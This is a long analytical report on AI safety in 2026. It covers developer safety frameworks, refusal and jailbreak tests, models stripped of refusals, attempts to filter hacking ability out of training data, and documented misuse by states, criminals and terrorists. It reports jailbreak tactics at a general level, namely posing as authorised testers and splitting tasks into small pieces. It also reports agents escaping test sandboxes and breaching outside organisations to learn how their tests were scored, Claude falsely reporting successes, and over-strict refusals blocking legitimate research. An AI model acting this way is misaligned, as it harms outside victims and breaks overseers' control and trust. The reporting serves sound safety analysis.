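Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic.

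The frameworks shared several weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role responsible for risk. Much of the wording also leaves decisions to the company's discretion, such as a statement that it "may consider" a pause.

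These scores show a real difference between companies, but they measure documents, and a company can do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Anthropic's score dates from before February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause whether or not it had a lead. A company that publishes no framework gets no score, so the worst performers may be missing from the list.

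The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. They graded each company in six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Meta came fourth, followed by two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

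Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last, although Europe regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. The company told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, most of which it publishes for download. That may account for some lost marks, but Z.ai and Alibaba also publish models and did better. The grades also depend partly on what companies disclose. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Their practices may be better than their grades, but outsiders have little reason to assume that a company takes precautions it won't describe.

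The reviewers found that even the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. All four had also gradually abandoned their bans on military uses. No company got an A in any category, and the reviewers considered all nine companies' efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

### Which requests models refuse

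A model's refusals are easier to test than a company's intentions. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each openly malicious or unauthorised. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks, which are pieces of wording designed to get around refusals.

CAISI then gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on the Chrome browser's code. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. Security researchers do the same work to fix flaws, and none of the tasks stated a harmful purpose. The two results are consistent if the model mostly reacts to how a request is worded. In that case, an extortion gang could get a good deal of help by not saying how it intends to use the attack.

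In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, where the only protection was the model's training, but tested the American models through their developers' services, with the filters that ordinary customers face. A criminal choosing between the models would have roughly these options, so the comparison is the right one for estimating misuse. It is less fair as a judgement of Z.ai, because CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which may filter requests.

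SaferAI, the research organisation behind the study of frameworks, tested models on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which retells a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The GLM-5.2 result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refuses most malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks resembled the technical exercises more than the openly criminal requests.

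UK AISI and CAISI similarly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to build attacks or from carrying out offensive operations on a simulated network. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure ability, so the test does not show how those models' safeguards compare with Kimi K3's.

Strict refusals block some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when American models declined to examine the code left by OpenAI's agents. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A company could therefore justify weaker refusals by saying they help researchers. That argument is stronger for hacking, where attackers and defenders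 use the same skills, than for detailed answers to sensitive questions about viruses.

Closed models also vary in safety. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports an assessment in which version 4.1 of the Chinese model DeepSeek was much safer than its predecessors and came close to leading closed models in several areas. However, it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over staying within its limits. A Chinese company made the assessment and a state newspaper published it, so independent confirmation would be useful.

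### What is left after a download

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, ran the broadest comparison of refusals in 2026. It sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make and scored each model out of 100, giving more weight to the most serious subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five models failed, and open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones.

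The exception was a group of models that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests, and all of them failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 as released and about 3 after alteration. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99 before alteration. The original refused a request about a terrorist organisation, but the altered version readily helped with it.

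People can make such alterations quickly and cheaply once they have the weights, but most users don't need to, because others publish altered versions. Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular models typically appear within three days of release. It found versions of one Alibaba model within a day and ran one on a laptop. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or free of safeguards, a wider category than the 8,000 or so entries found under the word "abliterated".

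The test measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether that person could use it. A small model from 2024 may answer a harmful request with advice that is vague or wrong. The three-in-five figure also appears to include the altered models. If so, fewer of the models failed in the form their developers released. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face says that a model without refusals isn't necessarily harmful, since refusals also block useful work. Many people do download these models for useful work, but a would-be attacker can use the same file.

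Refusals are only one of the protections a developer loses by publishing weights, and UK AISI points out that the loss is permanent. The table lists the main protections.

| Protection | On the developer's own service | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work imperfectly, but the developer can improve them | Anyone can remove them |
| Filters, monitoring and bans | Work imperfectly, but the developer can improve them | Gone, unless the new host adds its own |
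| Dangerous material left out of training | Lowers the model's ability | Still lowers it, unless someone retrains the model |

The difference in safety between a careful developer's model and a careless developer's model therefore shrinks once both are published. If one developer spends a year training its model to refuse and the other spends a week, the models will respond very differently to an honest teenager's reckless question, but someone who looks for an altered version will get past the refusals of both. Only the measure in the last row of the table gives the careful developer a lasting advantage, and it makes the model less useful.

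### When a company finds a danger

The companies with the best safety grades had the most alarming incidents of 2026. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real outside systems without permission. These incidents were not misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders.

OpenAI's case, the attack on Hugging Face, is the best documented. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents were taking a hacking test in which they were supposed to be isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

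OpenAI has some of the most elaborate safeguards in the industry, but it took a week to notice that hundreds of its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and that some of the break-ins happened as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

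Even strict filters on customers' requests do little to prevent this kind of failure. The agents were working for the developer, inside its own tests, and the barrier between the test and the internet failed.

Chinese developers have published fewer such cases, but this is weak evidence that they have had fewer, because a company has to monitor its agents to discover an incident and then decide to report it. Some Chinese models have shown signs of similar trouble. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack other companies. Several research groups found that Alibaba's recent Qwen models occasionally try to contact Alibaba's servers when run locally. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that one Qwen model tried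 to upload a line of text in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. The security companies that reproduced the behaviour thought it was more likely an accident of training than a deliberate back door, though none ruled out a back door.

The companies' responses differed less than their reputations would suggest. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and more of it in September, and Anthropic has kept its most capable hacking models from the general public. By November 2026 several Chinese companies were holding back too:

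- Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights.
- Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it.
- Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3's security in August, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, before it published the weights.

DeepSeek, whose earlier models have a poor safety record, may restrict some capabilities. Colville reports that one of the company's researchers told a conference in Wuzhen that open release could amplify AI's safety problems, and that the company was exploring such restrictions.

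It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is voluntary. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on certain AI hacking tools, which the companies had good reason to expect. Moonshot announced its model about a week later. The company probably started earlier, since a week is little time to filter the data and retrain a model, but it may have known the proposal was coming. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to withhold its weights, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access. The motive makes no difference to a hospital under attack, but it affects whether the restraint would last if Beijing changed its position.

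### Does removing dangerous training data work?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test because Moonshot published results for versions with and without hacking material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which was released three months earlier. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws during this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

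Moonshot then compared the versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, according to Colville.

Filtering prevented 9.5 of a possible 57.5 percentage points of improvement, or about a sixth. This slightly understates the effect, because a model that already solves nearly everything has few points left to gain. Converting the scores into odds, as CAISI does when it calculates lags, corrects for this.

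| Version | Tasks solved | Successes per failure | Points above Kimi K3 on a scale like CAISI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 0.5 | 0 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 4.3 | 375 |
| K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% | 9.5 | 515 |

On this scale, filtering removed 140 of 515 points, just over a quarter of the improvement. Moonshot took about 14 weeks between the two models, so filtering set back their progress in hacking by roughly four weeks. This is a rough estimate from one company's figures on one test, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified them. But Moonshot had a reason to make its precaution look effective, and the effect is small even in its own figures.

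The explanation seems to be that hacking is largely programming. A model that learns to understand a large program, predict how it will behave and test its guesses has learned most of what it needs to attack that program. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it as long as general coding skill keeps improving. The result may not carry over to biology. Developers might be able to remove specialised knowledge about viruses without doing much damage to a model's other abilities, whereas a model sold for coding has to understand code.

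Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on its own hacking tests. Unlike Alibaba's Qwen, the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. This suggests that Moonshot relied more on filtering than on refusals, which is a sensible priority for a model whose refusals anyone can remove. The tests don't show how the model would respond to an openly criminal request.

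Moonshot published the weights anyway, on 4 November according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access lets more organisations check old software that nobody else inspects. The argument about defenders has some force, as Hugging Face's experience showed. But the rule sets no fixed limit, so each time a closed model improves, Moonshot may publish something more dangerous, even though its model lacks the closed model's filters and monitoring. OpenAI's clause about competitors has a similar weakness.

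### Country, openness or company?

CAISI's results seem to support the common view that the gap in safety is between America and China, but its safeguard tests compared the Chinese models only with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If CAISI had included Grok, which failed badly in FAR.ai's tests, American developers might have looked less careful. Every Chinese model in the comparison was open-weight and every American one was closed, so the tests can't separate the effect of a developer's country from the effect of publishing weights.

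Tech Against Terrorism's results come closer to separating the effect of a developer's nationality from that of open release. Open-weight models scored about the same as closed ones. Since so many of the leading open models are Chinese, this suggests that neither Chinese training methods nor openness itself makes models much worse at refusing. Removing the refusals then lowered an American model's score by more than 90 points, and the model from Abu Dhabi was no better protected. For a determined attacker, most of the gap between what the strictest and the laxest developers offer therefore comes from open release, whatever the developer's nationality.

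Nationality matters mainly because Chinese companies publish so many of the strongest models. Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. Chinese regulation has also focused more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, whom The Next Web cites. The draft export ban suggests that this is changing. National differences that rest on business strategy and regulation can shrink quickly, as with Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights.

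Companies within the same country also differ. Z.ai ranked above DeepSeek, and Anthropic ranked far above xAI. GLM-5.2 refused more biology questions than its Chinese competitors, and Qwen refused some hacking questions that Kimi K3.1 Pro answered. These differences matter most for users who don't modify the model, such as an angry employee or a curious teenager, and for closed models, whose safeguards stay in place. They matter less for a capable gang with a downloaded model.

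It is therefore fair to call some developers markedly less careful, as long as the specific risk is named. Moonshot and Z.ai took some precautions, but both have published models that can build working attacks and have no lasting protections. That is a serious lapse where the risk is misuse by criminals. But OpenAI and Anthropic have had worse publicly known failures to contain their own agents than Moonshot or Z.ai.

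## What hostile states, criminals and terrorists have done and could do

Governments and criminals already take advantage of weak AI safeguards, mostly to break into computers. Terrorists have done much less with AI, although people most fear a terrorist with a biological virus. The best evidence is what investigators have caught these groups doing. Tests of what a model could help them do are weaker evidence, because they can't show whether anyone would try. Forecasts are weaker still, but nothing else covers attacks that haven't happened.

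### Espionage by governments

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers a Chinese state operation. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, then had it attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six points in each attack to decide what to do next. Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened, such as obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, so the operators still had to check its results.

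Other attackers soon adopted the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covering December 2025 to August 2026, found it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. One Russian group, which Anthropic links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the software behind a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The group's AI agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote it until it went undetected. Security companies have long slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forced attackers to rebuild the tools by hand. Anthropic thinks a capable group can now, "at least in theory", rebuild its tools faster than defenders can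 respond.

A larger campaign began on 17 October 2026. The American security company CrowdStrike blames Vapor Panda, an espionage group it links to China, so this is suspected state spying, although Ding and Anderson write only of "hackers". CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group ran DeepSeek and a second commercial model inside ARTEX, free software that lets language models plan and carry out an intrusion. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence and chip companies.

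It is unclear how many of those attacks succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group's activity inside nine organisations. CrowdStrike also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had got into about 140, but that figure includes intrusions in which the company has only moderate confidence. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives both numbers and reports that ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40.

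The methods were familiar. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent security keys from a 2022 file, and the victim had probably never changed them. A person still chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points. AI mainly let the group attack many more organisations at once, and one that had kept up with ordinary security work would have been harder to break into.

The attribution to China relies on CrowdStrike's claim. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google threat researcher who described the campaign as a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's tools. That description doesn't fit a state intelligence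 service well, though a state can also hire such people.

Other companies have seen similar attacks. Microsoft attributes the break-in at a cloud backup service to Storm-0940, another group aligned with China, and says that in several cases the group went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The Google researcher said there was still no evidence of hacking without human involvement. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the attackers it caught were using AI to speed up old methods and hadn't gained new kinds of attack from its models. Most of the 2026 cases still fit that description, but speed alone matters, because a hospital whose staff read security alerts only each morning can't stop an intruder who needs three hours.

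### Weapons and surveillance

Governments and people who work for them also use AI for purposes other than hacking. Anthropic banned a user in China, apparently a military-industrial researcher with links to the army's science academy, who had Claude build software for deciding which air defences to attack first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A user linked to Iran had Claude compile handbooks for tracking American warships from public information. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) says that North Korea uses AI to help its agents pose as remote IT workers, and that the money this brings in goes to the regime's weapons programmes.

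Some governments use AI against their own citizens. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system runs on local models, so it doesn't need Claude. Mali's government isn't an adversary of the United States the way Iran's is, so a count of misuse by "hostile states" would leave this case out.

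It is hard to tell how much AI added in these cases. Anthropic says the people developing weapons already had the expertise and the hardware, and used Claude to write the software. An army with thousands of engineers could have written it without AI. AI probably helps small teams more, such as a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write the software for a swarm of attack drones. They tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto circuit boards.

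### Criminals and lone hackers

Anthropic also investigated people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. For about three weeks, an attacker also used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others. Attackers with stolen keys don't need their own accounts, so identity checks on new customers won't stop them.

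Anthropic says investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state or a criminal was behind it. This makes it harder to compare the danger from different groups, because some of the attacks that investigators used to attribute to governments, believing only governments had the skill, may now be the work of a few individuals. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably behind an earlier ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions. Google has seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August. Its author withdrew the software in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

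CrowdStrike studied four other groups that had used AI in attacks between May and August. *WIRED* reported on the study in October, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises the findings. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina. Two of the others showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets. People fear that AI will help weak attackers in this way, though nobody knows how far those two groups would have got without it.

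The four groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. Anthropic has one of the best safety grades in the industry, yet the groups often got past its safeguards by saying they were doing authorised security testing, as GTG-1002 had the year before. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

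Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards. This is somewhat encouraging because it may mean that the safeguards work, but it may also mean that older models were good enough for hackers, or that Anthropic missed something.

The number of attacks by AI agents seems to be rising quickly. CrowdStrike counted about 45 in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of the increase could come from CrowdStrike getting better at recognising these attacks, and two months are too few to establish a trend.

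### Terrorists and lone attackers

Tech Against Terrorism tested which requests models refuse and also looked for signs that terrorists were using the models. CBS News reports that the organization found no evidence of use by terrorists or extremist groups, apart from one extremist chatbot.

The terrorism researchers Broekaret and Clarke write that extremists have used AI for propaganda and to plan operations, and that chatbots have helped to radicalise individuals. Police said that a soldier who set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. The FBI said that a man who bombed a fertility clinic in California that May had also consulted a chatbot, which it didn't name. In both cases the attacker was the only person who died. The chatbots may have saved the men time, but there is no sign that AI made either attack more destructive.

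In the most serious case that Anthropic reports, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group gave several copies of Claude separate jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

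Anthropic doesn't name the group, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the context makes clear that it is the Houthi movement. The United States lists the Houthis as a terrorist organisation, but they also govern territory and receive support from Iran. If they count as terrorists, Tech Against Terrorism's finding needs a large exception, because terrorists have used a leading American model for serious weapons work. It needs at most a small one if they count as a government.

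Tests show that models could help terrorists more than this. Tech Against Terrorism found that an open-weight model helped at least seven times as often when testers said they were researchers rather than terrorists. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of an earlier Kimi model in a week, and the model then answered questions about bombs and chemical weapons. But the answers would also have to be right, and a terrorist would have to be able to act on them.

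Forecasts about terrorists' use of AI tend to be cautious. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely on ordinary commercial and open-source tools, that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about as important as weapons of mass destruction. The few known cases support this, since the attackers used explosives and rockets. Lopez Conte (2026) is more worried about downloadable models. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, examines the growing risk that malicious non-state actors will use these models, and why policy hasn't kept up. The known cases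 may remain small, but a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so a terrorist who uses one is much less likely to appear in any company's report.

### Scientists working on dangerous viruses

Anthropic's September report also described five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no company had published such evidence before. The users were professional scientists, not terrorists, and several worked in state-supported programmes. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* notes that Anthropic doesn't claim they meant any harm.

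In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request involving a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic then discovered that the request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days of being banned and later programmed the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's strict filter mainly determined which model answered them.

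Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters restricted this person to Anthropic's weaker models, and the company thinks Claude provided only limited uplift. In a third case the filter wasn't triggered, because the application's stated aim was to weaken an orthopoxvirus, the group that includes smallpox. Claude Opus 5 wrote the whole application in about an hour. The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms, which can also lead to painkillers and other medicines.

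Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity from institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian. The company says the cases don't mean a biological threat is imminent. The cases are good evidence that state-linked virologists want American models and will go to some trouble to get them, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone without a laboratory or a degree.

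### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about novices is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it.

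These percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The usual estimate for the ratio of the two success rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 2.8. The result therefore fits a world in which AI makes novices far less likely to succeed, and also one in which it nearly triples their chances. If AI really had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed it about seven times in ten.

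Results for the individual tasks are a little more informative, because more people completed them. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have given these novices modest help with single steps, but hardly any of them could put all the steps together.

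The trial is good evidence against the claim that anyone with a chatbot could make a virus in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about late 2026. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. AI agents can also operate specialised biological software by themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that combining agents with this software may create abilities that testers would miss if they examined each separately.

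Better models might still help novices little if the main obstacle is manual skill, though the trial's result for growing cells is weak evidence that advice can improve practical work too. Repeating the trial with current models and several times as many people would be more informative than further debate about the old one.

### What Aum Shinrikyo couldn't buy

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known non-state group to have tried to make weapons of mass destruction. By the mid-1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets that some estimates put at up to $1 billion. Its leader wanted to kill people on a large scale, and the police largely left the cult alone until 1995.

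Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and released what it had produced, with no known effect. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill. Scientists later found that the bacteria matched a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its leader had wanted to kill far more, but the cult had destroyed most of its sarin after a newspaper report made it fear a police raid, and it made the batch for the subway in a hurry.

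Aum therefore had money, time and intent, but it lacked other things that it needed. A chatbot could have supplied some of them.

| What held the cult back | Could advice have helped? |
|---|---|
| Its scientists made mistakes and didn't recognise them | Yes, probably more than with anything else |
| It could recruit experts only from among its followers | Partly, since a model needs no recruiting and won't inform the police by itself |
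| It never had a dangerous strain of anthrax | Advice might have revealed the problem, but couldn't supply the material |
| Its members lacked practical laboratory experience | Somewhat, if the trial's result for growing cells is a guide |
| Fear of a raid made it rush | Very little |

Advice from an AI model would probably have helped Aum more than it would help most terrorists, because the cult already had the buildings, staff and money that a lone attacker lacks. A better model may therefore make the most difference to a small number of well-funded groups that lack knowledge. Aum is almost the only known example of such a group that also wanted to kill large numbers of people, and one example isn't enough to estimate how many more there might be.

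The Aum cult's scientists would also have needed to tell good advice from bad. GTG-1002's operators could find out within seconds that a password didn't work, but a mistake in a biological procedure may not show up for weeks, if at all. Aum released anthrax without realising that it was harmless.

### Official warnings and expert forecasts

Official assessments agree that AI makes existing attacks faster and cheaper, but are much vaguer about mass killing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make hacking more effective, but that anyone was unlikely to fully automate an advanced attack before 2027. That forecast has held so far for criminals and spies, at least in the cases Google has seen. The closest case to a fully automated attack came from OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

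In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could lower the barriers to chemical and biological attacks for people at every skill level, but the models it was describing are now very old. More recently, *The New York Times* reported that American security officials were increasingly concerned about terrorists' use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices who want biological weapons. The tests were too limited to settle the question, though people often quote the result as if they had found that the models do help.

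Analysts base these assessments on secret intelligence, company reports and investigations of known attacks, and express their judgements in terms with agreed probability ranges. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35% on the British scale and 20 to 45% on the one American intelligence agencies use, so a government told that a catastrophic attack was "unlikely" would still have good reason to be alarmed. The lowest term on the British scale, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%, so it can describe a chance of 1 in 25 or 1 in 25,000.

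*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those in their own field. For each risk, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, both if governments and companies carry on as they are and if they take sensible, affordable precautions.

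| Risk | Carrying on as now | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The second row covers deliberate misuse. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone, though it would have to be very large. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, the most destructive cyberattack up to 2017, at $10 billion. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have estimated the chance at 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. Most of that difference probably comes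 from the definitions.

The estimates are too close to settle which danger is greatest. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5% and overlaps heavily with the interval for concentration of power. These intervals show how much the average would vary with a different selection of experts, but not how far the experts as a whole might be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not measured frequencies. The study also doesn't divide misuse between states, criminals and terrorists, so an expert who mainly fears governments and one who mainly fears lone attackers could both have answered 21%.

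### Estimating attacks that haven't happened

There has never been a biological attack that used AI, so nobody can estimate next year's risk from past attacks, as an insurer does with car accidents. A few years without an attack add little information. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of such an attack is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. The chance of five years without one is 77% at the higher figure and 98% at the lower, so after five such years they should still give the higher figure a 44% chance of being right. It would take nearly 60 years without an attack to make a yearly chance of 5% look implausible by the usual statistical standard, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

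Intentions are also hard to see. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests tend to come from less capable people, since skilled ones present their work as medicine or defence. Some people working on a weapons project may not know its purpose. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists who believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a company that reads every message can mistake a harmful project for a harmless one, or the reverse, and a mistaken accusation could endanger innocent scientists.

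Investigators' detailed knowledge of AI-assisted hacking also comes mostly from attackers who were careless or who used a company that was monitoring its users. All four groups in *WIRED*'s report had left their servers open to anyone on the internet, as Vapor Panda had at times, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals exposed his own server's address. More careful attackers may be better at hacking with AI, or there may be very few of them.

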